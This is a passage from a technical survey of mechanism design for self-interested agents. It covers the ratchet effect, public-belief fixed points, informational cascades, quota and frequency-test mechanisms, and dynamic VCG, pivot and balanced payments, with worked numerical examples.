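Suppose one task arises in each of ten rounds. Agent 1 does a task at a cost of 1 if it is able and 3 if it is not, and only agent 1 knows which. Its partner can do any task at a cost of 2. The partner hands out the tasks and wants to keep the pair's total cost low, while agent 1 cares only about its own cost. Agent 1 is able with probability 0.4, so its expected cost per task is $0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 3 = 2.2$. This is more than 2, so the partner does the tasks itself unless it learns more.

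Agent 1 can show that it is able by volunteering for the first task, which an agent with a cost of 3 would never do. But its partner would then give it the other nine tasks too, for a total cost of 10. If it stays quiet, it bears no cost. An able agent therefore hides its ability, and the pair's total cost is 20 when it could be 10.

Economists call this the ratchet effect because good performance raises later demands. *Truthful Equilibria in Dynamic Bayesian Games* (Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille, 2013) connects it to a lack of commitment, meaning that the partner cannot bind itself to ignore what it has learned. In this example, even a binding promise to ask for less would fail, because a single task is worse for agent 1 than none. The partner would have to offer something in return.

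### A fixed point at every stage

The public-belief method for teams has a counterpart for self-interested agents. Vasal (2018), in *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, develops it for agents with fixed types, which may be correlated, and public actions. Each agent's strategy depends only on its own type and the public belief $b$. A prescription $\gamma_i$ may now randomise, so $\gamma_i(a_i \mid \theta_i)$ is the probability that type $\theta_i$ plays $a_i$. After the actions $a$, the new public belief is

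$$F(b, \gamma, a)(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\prod_i \gamma_i(a_i \mid \theta_i)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\prod_i \gamma_i(a_i \mid \theta'_i)}.$$

A team's coordinator picks the prescriptions that maximise a single value. With separate rewards, every type of every agent has its own value $V^i_t(b, \theta_i)$. The prescriptions $\gamma^*$ for belief $b$ must satisfy, for each agent $i$ and each type $\theta_i$,

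$$\gamma^*_i(\cdot \mid \theta_i) \in \arg\max_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_i(a, \theta) + V^i_{t+1}\big(F(b, \gamma^*, a),\, \theta_i\big) \;\big|\; \theta_i \big],$$

where agent $i$ draws its own action from $\alpha$ and the others follow $\gamma^*$.

This is a fixed-point equation because the unknown $\gamma^*$ appears on both sides. On the left it describes what agent $i$ does, while inside $F$ it describes what the others think agent $i$ does, which they use to interpret its action. An agent that deviates changes its action but not how the others interpret it. A solution is therefore a set of prescriptions that stay optimal once everybody expects them.

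In the task example, "volunteer if able" fails this test because, if the partner expects it, volunteering proves ability and costs an able agent 10, while staying quiet costs nothing. "Never volunteer" passes. A coordinator minimising total cost would compare 10 with 20 and choose "volunteer if able".

Vasal's method solves the equation for every possible public belief, working backwards from the last round. A forward pass then starts from the prior, reads off the prescriptions and updates the belief after each round. Vasal proves that the result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every agent's strategy is optimal after every history given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. No agent can gain by switching to another strategy, even one that uses the whole history.

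The computation grows linearly with the number of rounds, whereas a direct search over complete strategies grows double-exponentially. However, this count treats solving each fixed-point equation as one step, and Vasal makes no claim about how hard that step is. A team can always find a best prescription, and choosing between tied ones doesn't affect the value. A fixed-point equation, by contrast, may have no solution, or it may have several with different payoffs, in which case the choice among them changes the values used in the equations for earlier rounds.

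A small change to the task example removes the solution. Suppose volunteering for the first task, which is agent 1's only chance to volunteer, earns a bonus of 2. An able volunteer gains 1 in that round and an unable one loses 1, so only the able type might want to volunteer. If it does so with any positive probability, volunteering proves ability, and nine further tasks turn the gain of 1 into a loss of 8, so it should stay quiet. But if no type ever volunteers, volunteering has probability zero and Bayes' rule does not apply. Vasal's update then leaves the belief at 0.4, the partner keeps the remaining tasks, and the able type should volunteer after all.

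The trouble comes from a jump in the belief from 0.4 to 1 as soon as the probability of volunteering rises above zero. The game has an equilibrium in which nobody volunteers because the partner would take any volunteer to be able, but Vasal's update rule excludes it. Vasal lists such jumps as one reason why it is still unknown whether a solution always exists. The method also seems to handle correlated types only if they are fixed. If correlated types changed over time, Vasal expects that agents would need beliefs about one another's beliefs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end.

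### Herding

Private information can also go to waste even when nobody wants to hide it. For example, a long line of agents might choose in turn between two restaurants, each initially equally likely to be the better one. Every agent wants to pick the better restaurant, sees all earlier choices and gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues introduced models of this kind in 1992.

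*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to study a planner that steers beliefs, and gives a simple rule for the agents' choices. Let $b$ be the public belief that the first restaurant is better and $q$ the accuracy of the signals. An agent follows its own signal if $1 - q \le b \le q$, including when it is indifferent. Otherwise it picks the restaurant that the public belief favours.

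With $q = 0.7$, the first agent follows its signal. If it picks the first restaurant, the public belief rises to 0.7. A second agent with the opposite signal is then exactly indifferent and follows its signal too. If both pick the first restaurant, the belief rises to

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.845.$$

A third agent with the opposite signal still believes with probability 0.7 that the first restaurant is better, so it ignores its signal. Everyone can work this out, so the third agent's choice reveals nothing about its signal and the belief stays at 0.845. Every later agent faces the same situation. This is known as an informational cascade. Each of these agents uses a constant prescription, like Player 1 in the "always L" trap.

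In each successive pair of agents, both signals are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. They differ with probability 0.42, which returns the belief to one half and restarts the process. About 15.5 per cent of groups ($0.09 / 0.58$) therefore end up in the wrong herd. A herd forms after about 3.4 agents on average, so even a line of a thousand agents uses only a few signals. A majority vote over just 11 signals would be right 92 per cent of the time.

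The loss arises because an agent ignores the value of its choice to later agents. Suppose the first agent that would join the herd followed its own signal instead, and everyone knew this. Its chance of being right would fall from 84.5 to 70 per cent, but the share of groups that end up in the right herd would rise from 84.5 to 89.7 per cent. A team with a shared reward and enough later members would accept that trade-off, but a self-interested agent that acts only once would not.

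Whether agents herd depends on the details of the model. *Decentralized Bayesian learning in dynamic games* (Vasal and Anastasopoulos, 2016) reviews work showing that agents eventually learn the truth if signals can be arbitrarily strong and the agents see enough of the earlier choices. Cascades also do not occur in a model where agents observe past choices through noise.

Repeated action alone does not prevent the problem. Vasal and Anastasopoulos extend the decomposition to agents that see only noisy signals of their own types. In their example, agents repeatedly decide whether to invest in a team, and each decision depends on the agent's estimate of the average type of all agents. No agent gains by obstructing the others' learning, yet at some public beliefs, actions stop depending on private information. Each agent still learns its own type perfectly over time, but from then on its estimates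 of the others' types never change.

### Quotas on claims

Honest reports would help in both cases, but only if they are credible. In the A-or-B example with separate rewards, agent 1 always claims a value of 3, and no one-shot procedure without payments does better than ignoring that claim. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows that a procedure can do better when the agents face many such decisions and must ration their claims.

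Suppose the two agents face the A-or-B choice in 100 rounds, and agent 1 has a new random value of 3 or 1 each time. Agent 1 must claim "3" in exactly 50 rounds and "1" in the other 50. The pair chooses as if the claims were true. Agent 1 gets plan A 50 times whatever it does, so it can only influence which rounds those are. If it claimed "3" in a round worth 1 and "1" in a round worth 3, swapping the two claims would gain it 2. It therefore reports as truthfully as the quota allows.

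The quota forces some lies, because the number of high values is rarely exactly 50. If agent 1 has 53 high values, it must claim "1" in three of those rounds. On average, it must lie about four times. Each lie lowers the pair's total by 1, because the pair gets either 2 from plan B instead of 3 from A, or 1 from A instead of 2 from B. The average total is therefore about 2.46 per round, compared with 2.5 under full information and 2 from ignoring agent 1.

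In one precursor to this idea, Robert Townsend showed in 1982 that an insurer can limit how often a customer claims to have had bad luck. Jackson and Sonnenschein's version applies to any decision rule that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other rule makes one agent better off on average without making another worse off. Efficiency gives agents a reason to be honest. If an agent gained by permuting its claims, for example by reporting strong preferences as weak and weak ones as strong, then applying the same permutation to the original rule would make that agent better off. It would not affect the other agents, because they would face the same frequencies of claims as before. The original rule would therefore not have been efficient.

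Quotas can reveal how strongly agents care about a decision. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two agents each favour one of two options, either mildly or strongly, with values of 1 and 2. A vote that settles ties by a coin flip achieves six sevenths of the possible gain over always flipping a coin, and it misses the rest because it cannot favour the agent that cares more. If a quota limits how often each agent can claim a strong preference, the agent saves those claims for the decisions that matter most to it, and over many decisions the agents can achieve nearly the whole gain.

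Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that in every equilibrium of their mechanism, the agents' average rewards approach the target as the number of decisions $K$ grows. The share of forced lies is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$. In the A-or-B example, it is about 4 per cent with 100 rounds and 0.4 per cent with 10,000. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*, had to loosen one bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness, but the theorem still holds and the share of lies still goes to zero. For bargaining between two parties, *A note on linked bargaining* gives a refined mechanism whose losses shrink exponentially.

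The quota has to match the true frequencies of the types. If agent 1's value were 3 in only 10 per cent of rounds, a quota of 50 high claims would make it also claim "3" in 40 rounds where its value was 1. The total would be $10 \cdot 3 + 40 \cdot 1 + 50 \cdot 2 = 170$, which is less than the 200 from always choosing B, so a wrong quota can be worse than no reports at all. This is a serious limitation for learning agents, which may not know the frequencies and would have to estimate them from the same reports the quota is meant to keep honest.

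Patience also matters when the rounds are played in sequence. A claim that agent 1 saves early may bring a reward only near the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 3 eleven rounds from now is worth about 0.94 today, so agent 1 would rather use the claim now on a value of 1. For a given number of rounds, Jackson and Sonnenschein's result for sequential play therefore holds only if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

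The agents must also be willing to take part. A run of bad luck can make the package unattractive. For example, a seller may value nearly every object highly but have to report low valuations to meet its quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein let agents reject the entire package after seeing the proposed decisions. If the target gives every agent strictly more than the outside option on average, rejections become rare as $K$ grows. Letting agents reject single decisions could make manipulation possible again, because an agent could lie and then opt out only where the lie hurts it.

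Finally, quotas help only if types change. If agent 1 had the same value in all 100 rounds, half of its claims would be false either way. The total would be 250 if the value were 3 and 150 if it were 1, for an average of 2 per round, which is what the pair gets by ignoring agent 1. In the task example, a rule that made agent 1 take four of the ten tasks would raise the average total cost from 20 to 20.8 if its ability were fixed. If its ability were redrawn at random each round and agent 1 knew in advance when it would be able, the same rule would lower the average to about 17.2.

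### Types that change slowly

Many types lie between these extremes. For instance, a firm's costs this month resemble its costs last month. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) shows why plain quotas can fail with such types and how to fix them.

In their example, two firms compete for one buyer per period, who pays at most $r$. Firm 1's cost is low or high, firm 2's is medium or very high, and each stays the same from one period to the next with probability $p$. As an illustration, suppose firm 1's cost is 1 or 3, firm 2's is 2 or 4, $r = 10$ and $p = 0.9$. The firms jointly earn the most when the one with the lower cost sells at 10. Because they are colluding, "efficient" here excludes the buyer's welfare. Firm 2 is cheaper only when its cost is 2 and firm 1's is 3, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average profit per period under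 honest reporting is $(10 - 2)/4 = 2$.

With a quota, firm 2 must claim a cost of 2 half the time. It can meet the quota perfectly by claiming 2 exactly when firm 1 reported 3 in the previous period. Because firm 1's cost usually persists, these claims usually coincide with firm 1's high costs, and firm 2 makes the sale in 45 per cent of periods. Its claims are now unrelated to its actual cost, which averages 3, but its profit rises to $0.45 \cdot (10 - 3) = 3.15$. The joint profit falls from 8.25 to 8.

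Escobar and Toikka replace the quota with a test of conditional frequencies. The test checks how often a firm makes each claim, given the previous period's reports and the other firm's current report. If firm 2 claimed a cost of 4 last time, it should now claim 2 in about 10 per cent of cases, whatever firm 1 reported. The deviating firm claims 2 every time after firm 1 reports 3, so it fails the test. From then on, the mechanism replaces the firm's reports with random ones that follow the true cost process.

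An honest agent almost always passes a suitable test, whatever the others do. It also faces nearly the same distribution of reports as if the others were honest, because they either pass the test or lose control of their reports. Since an agent's reward depends on the others' types only through their reports, it can guarantee itself almost its target reward by being honest. Every agent therefore gets at least about that much in any equilibrium. The target is Pareto efficient, so no agent can get much more without pushing another below its guarantee. This argument doesn't require solving for the agents' strategies or tracking their beliefs, which made Vasal's equations hard.

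The test still depends on something carrying out the chosen actions. Without a planner, the agents do so themselves, since they can all compute the test from the public reports. If firm 1 deviates from the prescribed price, firm 2 charges a very low price for a while, which deprives firm 1 of profit. Firm 2 then gets more than its usual share of sales to make up for its losses during the punishment.

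Escobar and Toikka conclude that sufficiently patient agents can come arbitrarily close to almost any Pareto-efficient outcome in equilibrium. The outcome must give each agent more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to by repeating one fixed combination of actions forever. With three or more agents, the possible payoffs must also vary enough for the group to punish each agent separately, as they do in nearly all games.

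The theorem requires that agents can talk, see all actions and know their own payoffs, that their types change independently of one another, and that every type keeps coming back. The last condition rules out fixed types because, as Escobar and Toikka note, in some games with fixed types even extremely patient agents stay well short of efficiency. If types change very rarely, agents may need to be extremely patient for the theorem to apply.

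### Future rewards as payments

Hörner and colleagues adjust an agent's future rewards after each claim, rather than using a quota to count claims or a test to check their frequencies. In the repeated A-or-B example, suppose a claim of "3" lowers agent 1's future rewards by a total of 1 and a claim of "1" raises them by 1. If agent 1's value is 3, it gets $3 - 1 = 2$ by reporting honestly and 1 by lying. If its value is 1, it gets 1 by reporting honestly and $1 - 1 = 0$ by lying. Agent 1 therefore reports truthfully in both cases.

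Agent 2's future rewards move the other way. When agent 1 claims "3", agent 2 gets 0 now and 1 later, and when agent 1 claims "1", agent 2 gets 2 now and −1 later, for a total of 1 either way. The agents deliver the promised rewards by choosing one plan or the other slightly more often in later rounds. Each adjustment is somewhat wasteful because it sometimes selects the worse plan, but over many rounds high and low claims roughly balance, so most of the promises cancel. The agents must be patient because the promised rewards come later and need to be spread over many rounds.

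Hörner and colleagues show how to reduce the repeated game to a collection of one-shot problems with such payments, so methods from ordinary mechanism design apply. Their construction covers cases that Escobar and Toikka's does not, including actions that others see only imperfectly and actions that change an agent's future type.

Persistent types complicate the accounting, because an agent with a good type today can also expect to do well tomorrow. Let $v$ be an agent's long-run average reward, $u(s)$ its reward in state $s$, and $h(s)$ the extra total reward it can expect from starting in state $s$. These satisfy

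$$v + h(s) = u(s) + \mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If agent 1's value in the A-or-B example stays the same with probability $p$, and the pair always uses the best rule, then $v = 1.5$ and a high value today is worth $1.5/(1-p)$ more than a low one. That is 3 when the values are independent from round to round, 15 when $p = 0.9$ and 150 when $p = 0.99$. The agents cannot use this head start as a payment, since it depends on the true type and not on the claim. They do have to allow for it when an action affects the next type, as when a firm's output today wears out its machines.

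Correlation between the agents' types helps here, although Escobar and Toikka's proof depends on independence. When one agent's observations carry information about another's type, the agents can check their reports against each other. In one of Hörner and colleagues' examples, an agent privately knows how many rounds remain until its partner next observes a certain event. The partner, which has only two types, cannot check a report immediately but can check it by waiting. If the correlation is informative enough, sufficiently patient agents can achieve almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could be forced to accept.

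Even when types are independent, honesty can fail if one agent's type directly affects another's reward. Hörner and colleagues give a game with two equally likely states, which only the first player observes. In one state, the first player wins 1 from the second if it plays top and the second plays left. In the other, it wins 1 if it plays bottom and the second plays right. Otherwise, neither wins anything. If the first player revealed the state, the second would always choose the safe side and the first would win nothing. By revealing nothing and choosing at random, the first player secures an average of ¼. No promise about the future can make it honest, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, which leaves no joint benefit to share.

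### Coordinating without talking

The remedies so far rely on agents' reports. Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning*, ask what agents can achieve if they see each other's actions but cannot talk. In each round, two players decide whether to invest at a cost $c$ between 0 and 1. Investing earns 1 if the other player also invests and a fixed, unknown state of the world is high, and nothing otherwise. Each player also gets a new private signal about the state each round, whatever the players do.

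Each player can learn the state without observing the other's actions, so the players cannot get stuck in ignorance as herding agents do. But to invest, each must be confident that the state is high and that the other is confident of this too. In a single round, a player gains from investing only if $px > c$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the state being high, $x$ is the probability it assigns to the other investing if the state is high, and $c$ is the cost of investing. If $c = 0.6$ and $x = 0.9$, $p$ must be above two thirds. If $x$ is below 0.6, the player does not gain from investing even when it is certain that the state is high.

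Basu and colleagues construct an equilibrium that alternates between two phases. In a cool-off phase, neither player invests and both collect signals. In an investment phase, each invests if its belief is above a threshold, and the phase continues until one refuses, which starts a new cool-off phase. Each cool-off phase is long enough for a player with very discouraging signals to become confident again if the state is high. If a refusal ended investment forever, a few unlucky signals could prevent the players from ever profiting from a high state.

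Basu and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor, the players eventually settle on the right action with probability 1. If the state is high, some investment phase lasts forever, and if it is low, both players eventually stop investing. But waiting reduces their rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 0.5, the proof requires every pause after a refusal to last at least 39 rounds. The players must be very patient for their rewards to come close to what they would get if they both knew the state from the start.

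The players in this result are perfect Bayesian reasoners who start the game with the same schedule of phases. Never investing is also an equilibrium, so learners without a shared schedule could both become certain that the state is high and still never invest, because neither expects the other to.

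## A planner that pays for true reports

Promises of future rewards can get agents to report their types truthfully, but only if the agents are patient and their types keep changing. A planner that can move money between agents needs neither condition, because it can pay or charge them for each report immediately, typically using VCG payments.

### The payment in a single round

In the A-or-B example with separate rewards, the planner would always pick B if agent 1 were absent, and agent 2 would get 2. Agent 2 gets 0 when agent 1's report leads to plan A, so agent 1 pays 2 whenever the planner picks A and nothing otherwise. If agent 1 values A at 3, it earns $3 - 2 = 1$ by reporting honestly and 0 by lying. If it values A at 1, it earns 0 by reporting honestly and $1 - 2 = -1$ by lying. Honest reporting is best in both cases, and the average total reward rises to 2.5.

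In general, let $u_j(o, \theta_j)$ be agent $j$'s value for outcome $o$, and let $f(\hat\theta)$ be the outcome with the highest total value according to the reports $\hat\theta$. Agent $i$ pays

$$p_i(\hat\theta) = \max_o \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(o, \hat\theta_j) - \sum_{j \ne i} u_j\big(f(\hat\theta), \hat\theta_j\big).$$

The first term is what the others could get without agent $i$, and the second is what they get with it. After paying, agent $i$ is left with

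$$u_i\big(f(\hat\theta), \theta_i\big) + \sum_{j \ne i} u_j\big(f(\hat\theta), \hat\theta_j\big) - \max_o \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(o, \hat\theta_j).$$

The last term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s report. The first two terms add up to the group's total value, which is what the planner maximises if agent $i$ is honest. The payment thus gives each agent a team's shared reward, minus an amount the agent cannot influence. The argument works even if the other reports are false, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do.

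Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy if the planner replaces the first term of the payment with any other function of the others' reports. Payments of this form are called Groves payments. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) point out in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* that the version above also satisfies individual rationality if no agent has a negative value for any outcome.

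The payment also removes the motive to hide an ability. In the ten-task example, each task has a cost of 1 for agent 1, if it is able, and 2 for its partner. Each task agent 1 takes on saves the partner 2, so the formula gives a payment of −2, meaning agent 1 receives 2. An able agent volunteers because it earns 1 per task, while an agent with a cost of 3 would lose 1 per task and doesn't volunteer. Revealing its ability doesn't hurt the able agent, because its pay depends only on the partner's cost.

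These payments require a currency that every agent values in the same units as its reward. Without one, agents have to rely on quotas and promises, or on a planner that only makes recommendations. Somebody also has to receive the money. In the A-or-B example, the formula charges agent 2 as well. Agent 2 pays 1 whenever the planner picks B, because agent 1 could otherwise have had A, which it values at 1. The planner collects 1.5 on average, leaving the agents only 1 between them, less than the 2 they would get by flipping a coin. Here the planner can pass agent 1's payments on to agent 2 and charge agent 2 nothing, because agent 2 has no private information to misreport. When both agents have private types, a refund that depends on an agent's own report can give that agent a reason to lie again.

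VCG payments also don't stop agents from profiting by lying together. In an auction described by Garrido-Merchán, one bidder values a first item at 6, another values a second item at 5, and a third wants only the pair, for 9. The first two win and pay 4 and 3. But if both claim a value of 9, each claim alone matches the third bidder's, so neither winner's presence reduces the others' total reported value, and both pay 0. The same lie would work even if their true values were 1 each, and the items would then go to bidders who value them at 2 in total instead of to the third bidder, who values them at 9.

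### Private states that change

Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, extend these payments to many periods. An agent's type is now a local state that changes over time and that only the agent sees. Each agent has its own Markov decision process with non-negative rewards. Some combinations of actions may be impossible, for instance when two agents need the same machine. In a taxi company, a driver's state is the cab's location, which the driver may misreport to get more fares. The planner knows every agent's rewards, transition probabilities and initial state. In each period, it asks the agents for their current states and carries out the joint action that is optimal for the reported states.

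Repeating the one-round payment would not be enough, because an action in one round can affect the other agents in later rounds. Suppose the agents face the A-or-B choice twice, without discounting, and agent 1's value is drawn anew each time. Choosing A in the first round uses up the materials for B, so B is worth 0 in the second. If agent 1's first value is 3, choosing A gives an expected total of $3 + 2 = 5$ over both rounds, and choosing B gives $2 + 2.5 = 4.5$. If the first value is 1, A gives 3 and B still gives 4.5. The planner should therefore choose A in the first round if the value is 3 and B if it is 1, as before.

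Now suppose the planner charges agent 1 only for the current round. If the agent's first value is 1 and it reports honestly, it earns nothing in the first round and 0.5 on average in the second, when it has an even chance of paying 2 for a value of 3. If it claims 3 instead, it loses 1 in the first round but gets plan A for free in the second, for an average total of $-1 + 2 = 1$. It therefore lies, and the group's total falls from 4.5 to 3.

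Cavallo and colleagues' first mechanism, Sequential-Groves, pays each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards in every period, as computed from their reports. They prove that honesty is optimal by checking a single lie followed by honest reports. The same reasoning covers any plan of lies. Suppose that all agents except $i$ report honestly from now on:

1. The payment to agent $i$ in each period equals the rewards that the others actually receive.
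2. Together with its own reward, agent $i$ therefore receives the whole group's reward in that period.
3. Its payoff from now on is the group's discounted total under whatever actions its reports bring about.
4. Let $V(\theta)$ be the highest expected total that any feasible joint policy can achieve from the true states $\theta$. A plan of lies only makes the planner follow some other feasible policy, so it cannot yield more than $V(\theta)$.
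5. With honest reports, the planner follows the optimal policy, and agent $i$ gets exactly $V(\theta)$.

The argument holds after every history, even one in which agent $i$ has lied, because the planner uses only the current reports. In the two-round example, an agent with a first value of 1 gets 4.5 by telling the truth and 3 by lying. The third step requires all agents to have the same discount factor. Otherwise, an impatient agent would prefer the group to get its rewards sooner, even if that made the total smaller.

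The drawback is that, with $n$ agents, the planner pays out $n - 1$ times the group's total reward on average. The second mechanism, Sequential-VCG, therefore subtracts a fixed charge from each agent's payment. Before play starts, the planner computes the total reward that the other agents can expect under the optimal joint policy. It charges agent $i$ a fraction $1 - \gamma$ of this total in every period, so the discounted charges add up to the full amount. Reports don't affect the charge, so honesty remains optimal. On average, the charges cancel the payments, so each agent keeps what it earns from its own process and the planner breaks even.

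This charge differs slightly from the usual VCG charge because it is based on what the others get with agent $i$ present rather than on what they could get without it.

### What kind of equilibrium this is

Honest reporting in these mechanisms is a Markov perfect equilibrium. This means that no agent can gain by changing its reports after any history, given the others' strategies and its own beliefs, and that each agent's report depends only on its current local state. The result of Cavallo and colleagues is stronger than this definition requires. Honesty is optimal whatever the other agents' current states are, so an agent doesn't need correct beliefs about those states.

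Honesty is nevertheless not a dominant strategy, because the argument holds only if the others are honest in later periods. Over several rounds, an agent can react to another's earlier report, which is impossible in a single round with simultaneous reports. Suppose the agents face the original A-or-B choice twice under Sequential-Groves, and agent 2 also reports its value for B. Agent 2 will claim 10 in the second round if agent 1 claims 3 in the first, and will truthfully claim 2 otherwise. If agent 1's first value is 1, it gets $2 + 2.5 = 4.5$ on average by being honest. By claiming 3 it gets $1 + 10 = 11$, since the planner pays it agent 2's reported reward. Agent 2's strategy is odd, but agents that are still learning may well react to each other this way.

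The agents must also be confident that the planner has the right model. If the planner's model values agent 1's high state at 1.5 instead of 3, the planner picks B after an honest report. Both agent 1 and the group then do better if agent 1 claims some other state that the planner values above 2. A planner that doesn't know the model has to learn it from experience, which raises new incentive problems.

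### Participation and the budget

Sequential-VCG makes participation worthwhile at the start, but not necessarily later. In Cavallo and colleagues' example, agent 2 earns 0.4 per period, and agent 1 is about to enter one of two equally likely states, which yield 1 or 0 in every period from then on. Agent 2 receives agent 1's reward and pays a fixed charge of 0.5, so it expects 0.4 per period. If agent 1's reward turns out to be 0, agent 2 gets $0.4 + 0 - 0.5 = -0.1$ in every later period and would like to quit. If the system regularly returns to a known state, for instance every morning, the planner can recompute the charge and let agents sign up again.

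Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, solve this problem by updating the charge as events unfold. Let $V_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$ be the best expected total that the others could achieve without agent $i$, starting from their current states. If the planner chooses action $a$ and the next states are $\theta'$, agent $i$ pays

$$p_i = V_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - \Big[\sum_{j \ne i} r_j(\theta_j, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V_{-i}(\theta'_{-i})\Big].$$

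Agent $i$ pays what the others could have had from now on without it, minus what they get in this period and could still get without it afterwards. In the two-round example, choosing A in the first round lowers agent 2's value by 2 in each round, so agent 1 pays 4. If agent 1's first value is 1, a false report now yields $1 - 4 + 2 = -1$, while a true one yields 0.5.

In the sum of payments over time, the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V_{-i}(\theta'_{-i})$ in one period cancels the first term in the next. From any period on, agent $i$ therefore expects the group's total minus the current $V_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$. Its reports can no longer change the subtracted amount, so the proof for Sequential-Groves also applies here. An honest agent expects $V(\theta) - V_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$, its marginal contribution to the group. This is never less than what it would get if the planner ignored it and served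 only the others, so after any history it has no reason to quit for that alternative. Bergemann and Välimäki call the mechanism periodic ex post incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is optimal even for an agent that knows everyone's current state, although later events may make it regret its report.

The payments can be much smaller than in a one-off auction. Suppose three agents each need a facility for one period, their tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent with the task worth 10 goes first and delays the other two by one period, which lowers their total discounted value from $6 + 0.9 \cdot 4 = 9.6$ to 8.64. It pays the difference, 0.96. If only one slot were available, it would pay 6.

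The mechanism also stops charging or paying agents once they can no longer affect any decision. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that, if the range of possible preferences is wide enough, it is the only efficient mechanism that does this and also guarantees honesty and participation after every history. The planner needs to commit only to the current period's payments.

*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) instead aims to balance the budget. Each report changes the payoff the other agents can expect from then on, and they pay the reporting agent the amount of this change. In the two-round example, agent 2 expects 1.5 before the first report, 0 after a claim of "3", and $2 + 1 = 3$ after a claim of "1". Agent 1 therefore pays 1.5 to agent 2 after a claim of "3" and receives 1.5 from agent 2 after a claim of "1". If B is still available in the second round, the amounts are −1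 and +1, the same as the promised future rewards that kept agent 1 honest in the repeated game without a planner.

If agent 1 is honest, these amounts average zero, so agents that help fund one another's payments cannot expect to gain by manipulating those payments. But this holds only on average over the other agents' current types, and an agent that knew those types might want to lie. The equilibrium also requires the agents to share correct beliefs about how types change.

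The table gives average payoffs over both rounds of the example, including payments.

| Mechanism | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential-Groves | 4.75 | 4.75 | −4.75 |
| Sequential-VCG | 3.25 | 1.5 | 0 on average |
| Dynamic pivot | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Balanced | 3.25 | 1.5 | 0 in every round |

The balanced mechanism doesn't ensure that agents want to stay after every history. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, Athey and Segal use repeated-game arguments to ensure this when the agents are patient and their types keep changing in a suitable way. The pivot mechanism needs no such conditions, but it leaves most of the gains with the planner.

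The pivot mechanism can also run a deficit. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that payments to the planner are never negative, but their model assumes that the others have the same options when an agent is absent. In trade they don't, because a buyer gets nothing without a seller. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, shows that the mechanism then charges the buyer only the seller's value and pays the seller the buyer's value, so the planner loses the difference on every sale. In Myerson's example, where the seller's value is 0 or 80 and the buyer's is 100 or 20, this loss averages 35 per meeting.

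Yoon considers covering such losses with participation fees. In Myerson's example, a seller with a value of 80 expects to gain only 10, as does a buyer with a value of 20, so fees that everyone accepts raise at most 20. If the two meet twice and their values are drawn anew for the second meeting, even these traders expect to gain $10 + 35 = 45$. Fees can then raise 90, enough to cover the loss of 70. If the values never change, which is also the hard case for quotas, the fees raise at most 20 per meeting and always fall short.

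Better-designed payments cannot avoid this conflict. Yoon proves that when the range of possible preferences is unrestricted, every efficient mechanism with periodic ex post honesty uses Groves payments. So the planner can choose only the part of each agent's payment that doesn't depend on that agent's report.

### One agent at a time

All these mechanisms need the optimal joint policy, which is usually too hard to compute. If ten agents have 20 local states each, there are about ten trillion joint states. Cavallo and colleagues therefore consider a special case in which only one agent can act per period and the other agents' states stay the same, as when a server processes one client's job at a time.

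John Gittins showed in the 1970s that this problem splits into one small problem per agent. The Gittins index of an agent in state $\theta_i$ is the best average reward per period that it can achieve if it runs alone and may stop at any time:

$$G_i(\theta_i) = \max_\tau \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau} \gamma^t r_i(\theta_i^t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau} \gamma^t\big]},$$

where $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop. The optimal policy always activates the agent with the highest index. With ten agents and 20 states each, the planner only has to solve 200 small problems, each with two actions.

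The index accounts for the value of information. Suppose agent 1 has an untested machine that is equally likely to yield 1 in every period or 0 in every period, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best rule is to try it once and stop if it yields 0. The expected discounted reward is $0.5 \cdot 10 = 5$ and the expected discounted time is $0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 5.5$, so the index is about 0.91, although the average yield is only 0.5. The planner should therefore test this machine before using agent 2's, which always yields 0.9.

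Because each index depends on only one agent, the agents can compute their own indices and report them. But no agent may influence the calculation of its own charge, so the planner bases each agent's charge on a simulation of what the others would have done without it. These charges are at least as high as those in Sequential-VCG, so the planner makes a profit on average instead of breaking even.

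In the multi-agent bandit problem, the agents also learn. Each agent owns one option with an unknown average reward, has private prior beliefs about it, and privately observes the results when the planner uses it. Every agent wants the planner to always choose its option. Cavallo and colleagues treat an agent's current beliefs as its local state, so the same payments lead to optimal joint learning in equilibrium.

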